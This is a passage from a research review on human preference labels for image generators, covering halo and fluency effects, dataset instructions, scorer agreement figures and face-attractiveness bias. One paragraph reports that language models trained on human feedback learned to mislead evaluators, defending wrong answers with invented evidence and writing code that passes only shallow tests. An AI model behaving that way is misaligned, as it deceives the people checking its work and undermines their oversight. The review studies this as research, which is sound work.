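The best-replicated result in this area is that people are more likely to believe statements they have seen before. In a typical experiment on this illusory truth effect, participants read a set of statements, wait minutes or weeks, and then judge the truth of a second set, half of which they have already seen. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, put the average difference between repeated and new statements at about 0.5 standard deviations. Researchers have found the effect in children, old people and even professional fact-checkers, and with trivia, fake news and health claims. Warnings reduce the effect but do not eliminate it. According to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, it is much larger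 when participants do not know how many of the statements are true.

A company that collects labels might hope to find the raters who are most easily swayed and leave them out. Zajdler and Schnuerch show why this is hard. The reliability of a person's measured effect, which is the correlation expected between two runs of the same test, is

γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

where L is the number of judgements the person makes on each kind of statement, and γ is the size of the real differences between people divided by the random variation in one person's judgements. Suppose γ is 0.25. Twenty judgements of each kind then give a reliability of only 0.38, and reaching 0.75 takes 96 of each. Adding more people does not solve the problem, because each person's score stays just as noisy.

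These experiments show that pleasant or familiar form can make a statement more believable. But most participants could not check whether Osorno is in Chile, so they had little else to base their judgement on. In one study that Zajdler and Schnuerch review, repetition had less effect on older adults when they already knew that a statement was false. Similarly, a rater who counts the boats knows whether the image has the right number. Fluency is more likely to matter when a prompt asks for something vague, such as a "tense" scene, or is so long that raters do not check every part of it.

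### Beautiful interfaces and ease of use

Research on computer interfaces comes closer to the problem of image labels, because people judge both beauty and another quality in the same object. Kurosu and Kashimura (1995) had 252 people in Japan rate 26 screen layouts for a cash machine. Layouts that people found more beautiful also tended to seem easier to use, with a correlation of about 0.59. Nobody had used the machines, so people were judging only how usable each layout looked.

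In *What Is Beautiful Is Usable*, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000) had people use a simulated cash machine with an attractive, average or unattractive layout. For some participants, the machine had delays and buttons that did not always respond. Even after using it, people rated the more attractive layouts as easier to use, and the delays and faulty buttons had no significant effect on these ratings.

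Later studies did not always find the same result. In *Is Beautiful Really Usable?* (Tuch, Roth and colleagues, 2012), 80 people shopped in an online store that was either attractive or ugly and either easy or hard to use. The store's beauty did not affect how usable people found it, but those who used the hard version found it less beautiful afterwards because using it had frustrated them.

One plausible reason for the difference is how much trouble the fault caused. A slow cash machine is a small nuisance in an experiment, while a confusing store keeps people from completing their task. A missing boat usually causes a hired annotator no trouble, so the annotator is more like the cash-machine users.

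### Shared and individual taste

A preference model that doesn't know who the rater is can learn only the tastes that raters have in common. Psychologists measure this common part by splitting up the variation in people's ratings. Apart from differences in how generous raters are overall,

variation in ratings = shared taste + individual taste + error

Shared taste is the variation between the images' average ratings, and individual taste is a person's consistent departure from those averages. Researchers have each person rate the same images twice to separate individual taste from random error, since only a real preference should appear both times.

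Hönekopp (2006) used this method on faces and found that shared and individual taste contributed about equally to judgements of attractiveness. Two groups' average ratings can correlate highly even when individuals disagree, because individual tastes cancel out in an average.

In *Stronger Shared Taste for Natural Aesthetic Domains Than for Artifacts of Human Culture*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) had people rate faces, landscapes, buildings, interiors and artworks. People agreed much more about faces and landscapes than about buildings or art. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to most people in similar ways, whereas responses to art depend more on a person's own history. Preference labels should therefore be more consistent for portraits and scenery than for abstract painting, and a preference model may learn to reward conventional beauty most strongly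 in portraits and scenery.

Reber and colleagues report that people without an art education tend to prefer simple, symmetrical elements, while those with one tend to prefer complex, asymmetrical elements. The contractors who labelled the HPSv2 data had no art education, so a model fitted to their choices may undervalue images that an art director would pick.

The halo effect can also follow individual taste. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, repeated an earlier experiment with 547 people, who met and rated one another. Raters had a more positive impression of people they personally found attractive, but the people whom the group as a whole found attractive did not make a significantly better impression. If this also happens with images, pooling several raters' judgements would cancel part of the error, but not any halo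 that follows shared taste. The rise in the median ratings of filtered faces suggests that some of the halo does follow shared taste.

Asking raters to give reasons, as a way to make their choices more careful, can change what they choose. Reber and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (1993) in which some people had to explain why they liked a poster before they chose one. Those who gave reasons got less pleasure from the poster at home than people who had followed their first reaction.

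### Confident and polished text

Experiments on machine-written text come closest to testing faithfulness, because researchers can compare raters' judgements with an independent check of the facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate language models' answers overall and to mark ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, irrelevance and contradiction. The overall scores reflected most of the errors but underweighted factual mistakes.

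The researchers then instructed models to write in either a more assertive or a less assertive style, and checked the answers for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed more of these errors when the writing was more assertive, so asking them about facts separately did not remove the influence of style. The models date from 2023 and made more factual errors than current ones, but the finding is about the people who judged them.

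The parallel between text and images is incomplete. Readers can reasonably treat assertive wording as weak evidence of accuracy, because it implies that the writer is sure of the facts, but golden light on a river is no evidence that an image shows the right number of boats. Raters can also see at a glance whether a boat is there, whereas they may have to look up a fact. Both differences suggest that the error should be smaller for simple objects in images than for facts in text.

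Wording that expresses doubt can also affect whether people accept an answer. In an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a simulated AI search tool. When the tool's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right.

Length has a similar effect to confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each was to be correct. People trusted longer explanations more, even though the answers were no more accurate. They also generally overestimated the model's accuracy, but less so when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own confidence. Some public leaderboards for text now adjust their rankings for length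 and formatting because both affect votes.

Training on such judgements can make errors harder to notice. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human feedback and then gave people a few minutes to decide whether the models' answers were correct. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and 18.3% on programming problems. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and wrote programs that passed the simple tests a hurried person would run but failed more thorough ones.

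## What the public image-preference datasets asked for and what their labels reward

A rater may choose the more beautiful of two pictures because they like it better, because its beauty makes it seem to match the prompt better, or because the written instructions tell them to. The instructions for HPD v2, one of the main public datasets, told raters to choose the better-looking picture in some cases where the other matched the prompt better. Developers tend to treat a preference label as a record of what people like, whatever the instructions were.

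Each of the main preference models has its own dataset: Pick-a-Pic for PickScore, ImageRewardDB for ImageReward, HPD v2 for HPSv2, MHP for MPS and HPDv3 for HPSv3. The first four differ in who judged the pictures and what the judges had to do.

| Dataset | Prompts | Judges | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 37,523 | 4,375 users, judging images for their own prompts | Pick the preferred image or declare a tie |
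| ImageRewardDB | 8,878 | Trained annotators, one per prompt | Score each image on several counts, then rank them all |
| HPD v2 | 107,515 for training, 400 for testing | 57 contractors, one per training prompt and ten per test prompt | Rank by appeal, with the prompt deciding close cases |
| MHP | 66,389 | 198 crowdworkers, three per pair | Score each image on aesthetics, detail, faithfulness and overall quality |

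HPDv3, the largest of the five, had at least nine judges for most pairs. Pooling that many judgements reduces noise, but it cannot correct a bias that comes from the instructions.

### The instructions for HPD v2

Wu and colleagues asked the HPD v2 annotators to consider the prompt and rank the images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". Their published guidance then lists two criteria, the match with the prompt and the quality of the image, and gives rules for when they conflict.

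Under one rule, if image A surpasses image B in "aesthetic appeal and fidelity", or if B is severely distorted and blurred, then "even if Image (B) aligns better with the prompt, Image (A) should take precedence". Fidelity here must mean how well made the picture is, since the rule applies even when B matches the prompt better.

This instruction is narrower than telling annotators to prefer beauty, since a picture that is slightly prettier but no better made does not clearly qualify. In both worked examples, the losing picture is badly made. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the winner has elf ears where the horns should be, but the loser has severe structural faults, repeated parts and blur. For a prompt about a pair of skis standing against a gate, the loser lacks clear outlines. Annotators who followed the examples closely would have learned to reject badly made pictures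 rather than to reward pretty details such as golden light on a river.

Under another rule, annotators who find pictures about equally appealing should read the prompt carefully and rank the pictures mainly by how well they match it. The rule's example is a prompt for a ginger-haired mouse mechanic in blue overalls, where a rater who cannot choose on taste should prefer the picture that shows a mechanic.

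A rater who obeys these rules therefore uses the prompt largely as a tie-breaker. A missing boat hardly matters if one picture is crisp and the other badly blurred, but it should decide the vote if both are crisp. Because the weight on faithfulness depends on how much better one picture looks than the other, no fixed pair of weights α and β describes such a rater.

The supervision probably strengthened the effect of the rules. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and quality checkers compared the rankings with their own. Wu and colleagues hired 61% of the applicants, including some who had disagreed with the checkers but could explain why. The checkers continued to review at least a tenth of the work.

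A label that favours the prettier, less faithful picture can therefore be the right answer to the question HPD v2 asked, but we can learn little from it about how often people would make that choice without the rule. Wu and colleagues say openly that the dataset is meant for research on "human aesthetic preference". Others who use the labels can easily lose sight of that purpose, and one team may treat the HPSv2 score as a measure of beauty while another treats it as a measure of satisfaction. Zhan, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation*, describe HPSv2 as a way to simulate users' preferences, and suggest using it to find the image that would please a user most. In the human evaluation of their own system, however, they had people rate relevance to the prompt separately from preference.

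### The instructions for the other datasets

Xu and colleagues, who built ImageRewardDB, also ranked other qualities above faithfulness to the prompt in their guidance: "For most tasks, fidelity and harmlessness are more important than image-text alignment." Fidelity, which is not quite the same as beauty, means that things have the shape and features they ought to have, whether or not the prompt mentions them. Spider-Man should have two legs, a unicorn should have one horn, and people should not eat noodles with their hands.

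The fidelity scale, which runs from 1 to 7, also measures beauty. The top score is for pictures that are free of errors and "beautiful and coordinated", and the bottom score is for pictures with obvious errors that seriously spoil their beauty. An annotator who followed the scale literally could not give the top score to a correct but plain picture.

Other parts of the procedure favour faithfulness. Annotators were supposed to rank an image higher if it clearly matched the text better and was only slightly worse in fidelity and harmlessness, unless the content was sensitive or a person's body was malformed. Before ranking, they also had to score every image for its match with the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, and the software rejected rankings that contradicted those scores. This made it hard to finish a ranking without thinking about the prompt. Wu and colleagues describe no such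 step for HPD v2.

For MHP, Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to score aesthetics, detail and faithfulness, with no order of priority, and to base the overall score on a combination of these and their own preferences. Pick-a-Pic's users received no criteria. If the instructions are a large part of the reason that labels favour beauty, the tendency should be strongest in HPD v2.

### What the raters read

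Raters can judge whether an image is faithful to its prompt only if they understand the prompt. Wu and colleagues took most of their prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection written by Stable Diffusion users. About 15% of those prompts name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% include "artstation", the name of a website for digital artists. Users add such words to get a certain look. Some prompts also contradict themselves, for example by asking for a hyperrealistic Renaissance oil painting.

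Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT strip out these words and rewrite each prompt as a single short sentence. One long prompt about the goddess Isis, with two painters' names and several conflicting styles, became a request for a regal depiction of her. The rewritten prompts are easier to check, which should help raters notice errors, but they also specify less. If nearly any picture of a regal woman satisfies the prompt, the two pictures in a pair will seldom differ in faithfulness, and raters will choose between them on looks.

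Annotators for both HPD v2 and ImageRewardDB also relied partly on machine translations of the prompts. Both sets of guidance tell them to look up anything unfamiliar, and the HPD v2 guidance warns that translation can garble names. The ImageRewardDB guidance lets them leave a few words unexplained if they think the words do not affect the score. An annotator who has misunderstood the prompt has to judge the images mainly by how they look.

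Pick-a-Pic's users had none of these difficulties, because they had written the prompts themselves. They also knew things the prompts left out. Kirstain and colleagues point out that users often start with an incomplete idea and write a prompt that lacks details. A user may then reject an image that matches every word of the prompt but not the idea, and an outsider would wrongly conclude that the user cared little about the prompt.

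### Which scores predict the choices

Researchers can estimate what the labels reward by checking how often different scorers give the higher score to the image the rater chose from each pair. The LAION aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, so any agreement with the raters comes from the look of the image alone. The CLIP score gives a rough idea of how well faithfulness to the prompt predicts the same choices.

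The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the raters, as a percentage. It gives two sets of figures for HPD v2, one from Wu and colleagues (2023) and one from Zhang and colleagues (2024).

| Scorer | HPD v2 (2023) | HPD v2 (2024) | ImageReward test set | MHP, overall | Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 76.8 | 72.6 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 56.8 |
| CLIP score | 65.1 | 71.2 | 57.1 | 63.7 | 60.8 |
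| ImageReward | 74.0 | 70.6 | 65.1 | 67.5 | 61.1 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 79.8 | 62.9 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Another person | 78.1 | – | 65.3 | – | 68.0 |

Random guessing would score 50% on every dataset except Pick-a-Pic, where it would score 56.8%. On Pick-a-Pic, a scorer gets half a point when either the scorer or the user, but not both, declares a tie.

The 2023 figures for HPD v2 are the most striking evidence that labels reward beauty. A program that never reads the prompt predicted a rater's choice almost as well as a second rater did, and beat CLIP by 11.7 points. HPSv2, which reads the prompt and learned from the same group of annotators, reached 83.3%, so reading the prompt and learning these raters' tastes together added only 6.5 points.

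None of the other datasets shows such a gap. On ImageReward's test set, the aesthetic predictor and CLIP scored almost the same, although Xu and colleagues got a lower figure for CLIP, 54.8%, in their own test. On MHP, CLIP was slightly ahead. On Pick-a-Pic, the aesthetic predictor did no better than guessing, and CLIP did a little better. The aesthetic predictor has a large lead only on the dataset whose instructions gave priority to beauty. This fits the idea that the instructions caused part of the effect, but the datasets differ in many other ways, including the generators that made the images.

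Even the gap on HPD v2 is uncertain. It is only 1.4 points in the figures Zhang and colleagues published for the same test set. The two papers report identical results for PickScore and HPSv2, but their ImageReward results differ by more than three points. Different versions of CLIP and the aesthetic predictor could explain why the scores for those two differ between the papers, but not why ImageReward's does. The reason is unclear, and quoting only the 76.8% leaves out a less dramatic published result.

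The selection experiment by Kirstain and colleagues, described earlier, gives another reason to doubt that raters simply want the images an aesthetic predictor scores highly. People preferred PickScore's selection to an unselected image about 71% of the time, to CLIP's selection equally often, and to the aesthetic predictor's selection 85.1% of the time. Selecting for beauty alone thus seems to have done worse than not selecting at all, although this comparison is indirect. The aesthetic predictor may have picked images that did not match the prompt, or its scores may simply have differed from the judges' sense of beauty.

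### Why HPD v2 suits an aesthetic predictor

For each prompt in the HPD v2 test set, annotators ranked nine images, each from a different generator. All nine generators are old, and some, such as LAFITE and a small public version of GLIDE, were poor even in 2023. Others, such as DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, were better. Wu and colleagues report how often two annotators agreed for each pairing of generators. Annotators agreed on 65.2% of pairs when comparing the two versions of Stable Diffusion, and on 93.1% when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE.

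Four of the nine generators (both versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and CogView2) also supplied images for the training set, and are clearly stronger than the other five. Averaging the published figures by group gives the following:

| Pairing | Number of pairings | Average agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Two stronger generators | 6 | 65% |
| Two weaker generators | 10 | 72% |
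| One stronger, one weaker | 20 | 85% |

More than half of the pairs in the dataset compare a strong generator with a weak one, and these easy comparisons account for most of the high agreement among annotators. When both generators were strong, annotators agreed no more often than ImageReward's annotators did.

A weak generator's picture is often blurred, distorted and unfaithful to the prompt at the same time. An aesthetic predictor can pick the loser from the blur, but we can't tell whether the rater objected to the blur or to, say, a missing boat. Pairs from two strong generators would be more informative, because they would show whether looks still predict the winner when neither picture is badly flawed. Wu and colleagues break down accuracy by generator only for HPSv2, which averages about 89% when a strong generator is compared with a weak one and 75% when both are strong, against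 83.3% overall. If the aesthetic predictor lost as many points as HPSv2 on pairs from two strong generators, it would score about 68% on them.

The choice of generators may also have put CLIP at a disadvantage. Two of the nine, VQGAN+CLIP and FuseDream, make pictures by searching for ones that CLIP scores highly, so their pictures tend to get good CLIP scores whether or not people like them. At least one of the two appears in 15 of the 36 pairings. HPSv2, which is built on CLIP, may have inherited some of this weakness. It predicted only 51.5% of the choices between VQGAN+CLIP and FuseDream, which is close to chance. CLIP's 65.1% therefore probably understates how well faithfulness predicts the choices in HPD v2.

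Pick-a-Pic's images came from a narrower and newer range of generators, mainly Stable Diffusion 2.1, early versions of Stable Diffusion XL and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Many pairs differed only in the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. This may be why the aesthetic predictor had so little success on this dataset. Users generally preferred a scale of 9 to a scale of 3. Kirstain and colleagues note that people tend to find high-guidance images more pleasing, so users may have chosen them for their looks, for a closer match with the prompt, or for both.

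### Separate ratings for the same pair

When a scorer predicts overall choices badly, either raters care little about the quality it measures or the scorer measures that quality badly. MHP helps distinguish the two because its annotators judged every pair on each quality. The table gives each scorer's agreement with the labels for each quality, again in per cent.

| Scorer | Aesthetics | Faithfulness | Detail | Overall |
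|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 82.9 | 69.4 | 60.3 | 62.9 |
| CLIP score | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| ImageReward | 74.8 | 75.3 | 58.3 | 67.5 |
| PickScore | 71.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 69.5 |

In MHP, the aesthetic predictor agreed with the aesthetics labels about as often as CLIP agreed with the faithfulness labels, and the two did about equally well on the overall label. Aesthetics and faithfulness therefore seem to have influenced the overall judgement about equally. ImageReward and PickScore, which learned from overall choices in other datasets, also agreed with the aesthetics and faithfulness labels equally often. If those choices had reflected almost only beauty, both models should have agreed more often with the aesthetics labels.

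The published results for HPSv2 and its predecessor, HPS, agree to within 0.01 of a point on all four labels. That is very unlikely for two different models and suggests a copying error. The faithfulness labels look easy to predict. In tests by Kim and colleagues, CLIP was right only 60% of the time when a prompt specified a number of objects, so it probably reached 82.7% on these labels by detecting coarser mistakes, such as a picture of the wrong subject.

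The aesthetic predictor in the table scored 69.4% on faithfulness without seeing the prompts. In more than two-thirds of pairs, it favoured the image that annotators judged more faithful. Beauty and judged faithfulness were therefore correlated in this dataset, which corresponds to a positive ρ in the simple model. One possible cause is that stronger generators make images that are both more beautiful and more faithful, since 80% of the pairs compare different generators. Results for the 20% of pairs that come from a single generator would help to test this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report them separately. Another possible cause is the halo effect, which only an independent check of the images' contents could reveal.

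Xu and colleagues found something similar when they compared the images that different scorers ranked last. The images the aesthetic predictor put last had lower average human ratings than those CLIP put last. They suggest that very poor image quality may affect people's judgement of whether the object in the picture is the one the text describes. This would be a reverse halo effect, in which ugliness makes people rate an image as less faithful. The judgement could also be accurate, because a boat can be so distorted that the image no longer shows a boat.

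### Six qualities and an overall rating

Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson went further than MHP by collecting ratings of six separate qualities. The overall rating correlated closely with aesthetics but only weakly with object adherence. People often cite this result first to support the claim that raters care little about faithfulness.

Parthasarathy and colleagues had each of their AI researchers rate about 30 pairs of images, or roughly 1,200 pairs in all. The prompts came from PartiPrompts, a public list of test prompts. For each quality, the rater said whether one image was much better, one was slightly better, or the two were equal, or marked the quality as not relevant. A group of college students rated part of the same data, and their ratings correlated with the researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88, so the result probably isn't peculiar to people who work in AI.

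The names of the qualities are misleading without the definitions that raters saw, which are in the appendix to Parthasarathy and colleagues' paper. "Object adherence" covers the "relevant objects from the prompt", while "compositionality" covers "physical compositional (location/count) details of the prompt". An image that shows one boat when the prompt asks for two therefore has a fault in compositionality, which correlated strongly with the overall rating. This suggests that raters do not ignore wrong counts. The overall rating was only weakly linked to object adherence, which concerns whether a kind of object appears at all, for instance when a prompt asks for a boat and a bridge and the image has no bridge.

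This is surprising, because a missing bridge seems at least as serious as a missing second boat. One explanation is that it rarely happened. A quality that hardly varies between two images cannot have a strong correlation with anything, however much people care about it. To see the size of this effect, let an overall rating depend on the difference in beauty, with weight α, and on the difference in objects, with weight β. If the two differences are unrelated and have standard deviations s and t, then

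correlation of the overall rating with objects = βt / √(α²s² + β²t²)

Suppose that raters care a great deal about objects, so that a missing one costs an image twice as much as a typical difference in beauty (α = 1, β = 2, s = 1). The correlations then depend heavily on how many pairs differ in their objects:

| Pairs in which one image lacks an object | Correlation with beauty | Correlation with objects |
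|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The raters are the same in both rows, and only the images differ. A study with capable generators and easy prompts would give results like the upper row, from which one might wrongly conclude that people care mostly about beauty.

Two results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, rated the same pairs, and its ratings agreed with people's better on object adherence than on any other quality, with a correlation of 0.50. People's ratings of objects therefore reflected real differences between the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged the pairs, and its overall ratings did correlate closely with its ratings of objects. The pairs apparently differed enough in their objects to affect the overall ratings of a judge that gave weight to objects, although a model's ratings of separate qualities may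 also correlate for reasons unrelated to the images.

The strong correlation with aesthetics may also come from the rating procedure, because each pair had only one rater, who gave all seven ratings in the same form. Someone who liked an image overall may have marked it up on everything, as the students did with the instructor's accent in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. We cannot tell from such correlations whether beauty raised the overall rating or the overall impression raised the rating of beauty. A cleaner design would have different people rate different qualities, or would check the objects against the prompt without asking raters.

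### How far the labels reward faithfulness

Labels can reward both beauty and faithfulness, and in these datasets they do. The preferred image had the higher CLIP score in about 57% of pairs on ImageReward's test set, 64% on MHP, and 65% or 71% on HPD v2, depending on the source. As far as CLIP can tell, then, the preferred image is more often than not the more faithful one. But CLIP also agreed with 68.1% of MHP's aesthetics labels, which suggests that it responds to looks to some extent. Some of its success may therefore come from the preferred images being more attractive.

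When Xu and colleagues mixed the CLIP and aesthetic scores, the mixture predicted people's choices better than either score alone. Each therefore contains some information that the other lacks. But the mixture was still much less accurate than ImageReward, so annotators must also have rewarded qualities that neither score captures. Correct anatomy is a likely candidate, because annotators found faulty bodies in about 21% of the images, far more often than any other defect on their list.

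The ImageRewardDB scores for faithfulness, fidelity and overall satisfaction followed roughly the same pattern across types of prompt. Images for abstract prompts generally scored lowest, although pictures of people had the lowest fidelity. All three scores tended to rise as prompts contained more phrases such as "8k" and "highly detailed", which users add to improve the picture without asking for any particular content. Xu and colleagues conclude that these phrases improve faithfulness to some extent. But such prompts may have been easier to satisfy because they had fewer words describing things an image could get wrong, or the extra polish may have made annotators more generous in judging how well the image matched the prompt.

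In *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewarding faithfulness raises preference scores, without using any human choices between images. They had a language model write a false caption for each of a million captioned images, close to the true caption but wrong in some visible way. For example, it might change three trees to five, move an object from inside to outside, or change the weather. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to associate each image more strongly with its true caption than with the false one, using the mathematics that direct preference optimization applies to winning and losing images.

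This method pairs one image with a true caption and a false one, so neither side of the comparison is prettier, and a generator can do well only by learning which words fit which picture. Generators trained this way scored higher on preference models as well as on faithfulness, and did better on both than generators trained with the usual methods on pairs of images. This suggests that preference scores reflect more than beauty, since the training didn't favour prettier images.

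The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears, for two reasons. First, before training the generator on captions, Cheng Xian and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same million high-quality images, and that step alone could have made its output more attractive. Second, the gains in preference are gains in the scores of preference models, which reflect whatever the original raters were asked to reward. Still, the result agrees with the figures for CLIP. These labels reward faithfulness somewhat, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 was weak enough to have plenty of room to become more faithful.

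## Attractive faces, from raters' choices to generated images

Mannering and colleagues had people rank pictures of faces under one of two instructions, to test how far instructions affect raters' taste for beauty. They then looked for the same bias towards beauty in preference models and generated images. Most of their experiments concern image quality, not faithfulness. The raters saw no prompt, and "fidelity" in the instructions meant how well made a picture looked. Faithfulness becomes relevant at the generation stage, where the prompt is for an unattractive face.

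### Ranking faces

Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces, believing that AI had generated all of them. In fact, two faces in each set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the other two came from a diffusion model trained on that collection. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards they rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

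The main analysis uses only the two photographs in each set, on the assumption that real photographs are about equal in fidelity. For each participant, the researchers subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one and averaged the result over the sets. Participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetics), and the tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). The fidelity instruction therefore seems to weaken the bias without removing it. These p-values don't measure how large the effects are.

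Attractiveness may only have broken ties in the fidelity result, because participants had to put one photograph above the other even if they saw no difference in quality. The photographs may also have differed in quality. None of them carried the collection's "blurry" label, but good lighting can make a face more attractive and also improve the photograph.

Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the tasks is another weakness. People rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and putting a face first may have made them find it more attractive.

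### Attractiveness and apparent realness

Attractive faces might rank higher for fidelity because they look more real. Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Too beautiful to be fake*, using 109 photographs of real people. Participants saw each face for half a second and rated its attractiveness. The researchers then told them, falsely, that AI had generated about half of the faces, and showed the faces again. Because the ratings came first, beliefs about AI could not have influenced them.

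The 145 participants in the analysis judged 44% of the photographs to be fake. Men were more likely to call a face real the more attractive they found it. To women, both attractive and unattractive faces seemed more real than average-looking ones. These results cover only faces of the sex each participant was attracted to, and the statistical model that included attractiveness explained about 2% of the variation in judgements.

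An experiment with 610 people, described in PsyPost's *People worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* (2023), points the opposite way. Participants were less likely to judge attractive, symmetrical and smooth-skinned faces as human. The difference may be due to the experiment's inclusion of AI-generated faces. If these are more attractive on average, attractiveness is a useful clue that a face is fake. Looking real therefore explains at most a small part of why attractive faces rank higher.

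### A simulated leaderboard

To see what the bias could do to a public ranking, Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate one. They used Elo, a rating system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

The researchers treated the photographs and the generated faces as two competing generators, each starting at 1,500 points. In one simulation, they used the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face from each set. The average attractiveness ratings were 34.1 for the photographs and 67.9 for the generated faces. In the other, they used the more attractive photograph and the less attractive generated face, and the averages were 63.5 and 53.7. The table shows the generated faces' lead in points, averaged over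 10,000 runs.

| Instruction | Generated faces more attractive by 33.8 | Photographs more attractive by 9.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | +117 | +3 |
| Aesthetic | +131 | −24 |
| Both together | +124 | −12 |

A lead of 124 points means winning about 67% of comparisons, while the photographs' 12-point lead in the reversed simulation means winning about 52%. The first lead is larger because the gap in attractiveness was more than three times as large in that simulation. Overall, the generated faces were rated more attractive, averaging about 61 against 49 for the photographs. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* also reports that people found generated faces more attractive than real ones.

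If the lead changes linearly with the gap in attractiveness, these figures imply about 3 Elo points for each point of attractiveness. The generated faces would then lead by about 19 points at equal attractiveness. This rough estimate from two simulations casts some doubt on the claim that attractiveness outweighed the better fidelity of real photographs. The participants' choices don't suggest that they saw the photographs as better made, even when they were asked to judge fidelity.

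Mannering and colleagues defend their assumption with an automatic detector, which rated the generated faces as more likely to be fake in 87 of the 100 sets. People can often tell the difference too. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, participants called real faces real more often than they called diffusion-model faces real. But a face can look slightly artificial without looking badly made, so the simulation supports only the narrower conclusion that a generator of attractive faces can beat an equally good generator of plainer ones. Mannering and colleagues describe the simulation as a constructed case that shows a vulnerability, not as a measurement of any real leaderboard.

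### Editing one attribute at a time

The next experiment tested whether preference models score attractive faces higher. Mannering and colleagues took 100 CelebA-HQ photographs and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time, such as pale skin, a pointed nose or attractiveness itself. They edited each photograph for 40 attributes at four random strengths, producing 16,000 images. Seven scorers rated every image with the caption "a photo of a face", and the researchers calculated how closely each scorer's ratings followed the strength of each edit.

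| Scorer | Strongest correlate | Correlation with attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2) | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Blond hair (0.37) | Not among its five strongest |
| CLIP score | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Not among its five strongest |

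Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of four of the five preference models, although for MPS a pointed nose tied with it to two decimal places. Neither scorer trained without preference labels shows this pattern. PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 are all built on CLIP, so the comparison with CLIP suggests that their bias came from preference labels.

The aesthetic predictor has its own biases. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that a strict cut-off on its score disproportionately kept images whose captions mention women and removed those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people. In the face experiment, its score likewise rose with earrings and arched eyebrows and fell with a moustache.

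Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's weaker bias comes from its annotators' instructions, which stress personal taste less, or from the scoring they did before ranking. But ImageReward is also built on a different model from the others, and one exception is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

An edit meant to change only attractiveness can also change age, makeup or the sharpness of the image. PickScore also rose with youth (0.56) and an oval face (0.55), and HPSv2.1 fell as faces became chubbier (−0.58), which suggests that these traits are closely linked. To avoid using the editing model, Mannering and colleagues scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five trained partly on real photographs. Its score correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 both in CelebA-HQ and in a separate collection whose faces people had rated for beauty from 1 to 5. Attractiveness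 also predicted the score better than any other CelebA-HQ attribute in a regression that discards weak predictors first.

A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in HPSv3's scores, so most of the variation comes from other factors. The correlations generally shrank when a language model wrote a caption for each edited image, and ImageReward's disappeared. The one-line caption in the main test leaves little to judge but the face, so the test probably overstates the bias on the detailed prompts that many users write.

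In one comparison, though, the bias outweighed an obvious difference in quality. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, produced an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, from 2026, redrew a blurred copy of it as an unattractive face with no obvious faults. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the older model's picture higher. This is a single pair chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

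### Asking for an unattractive face

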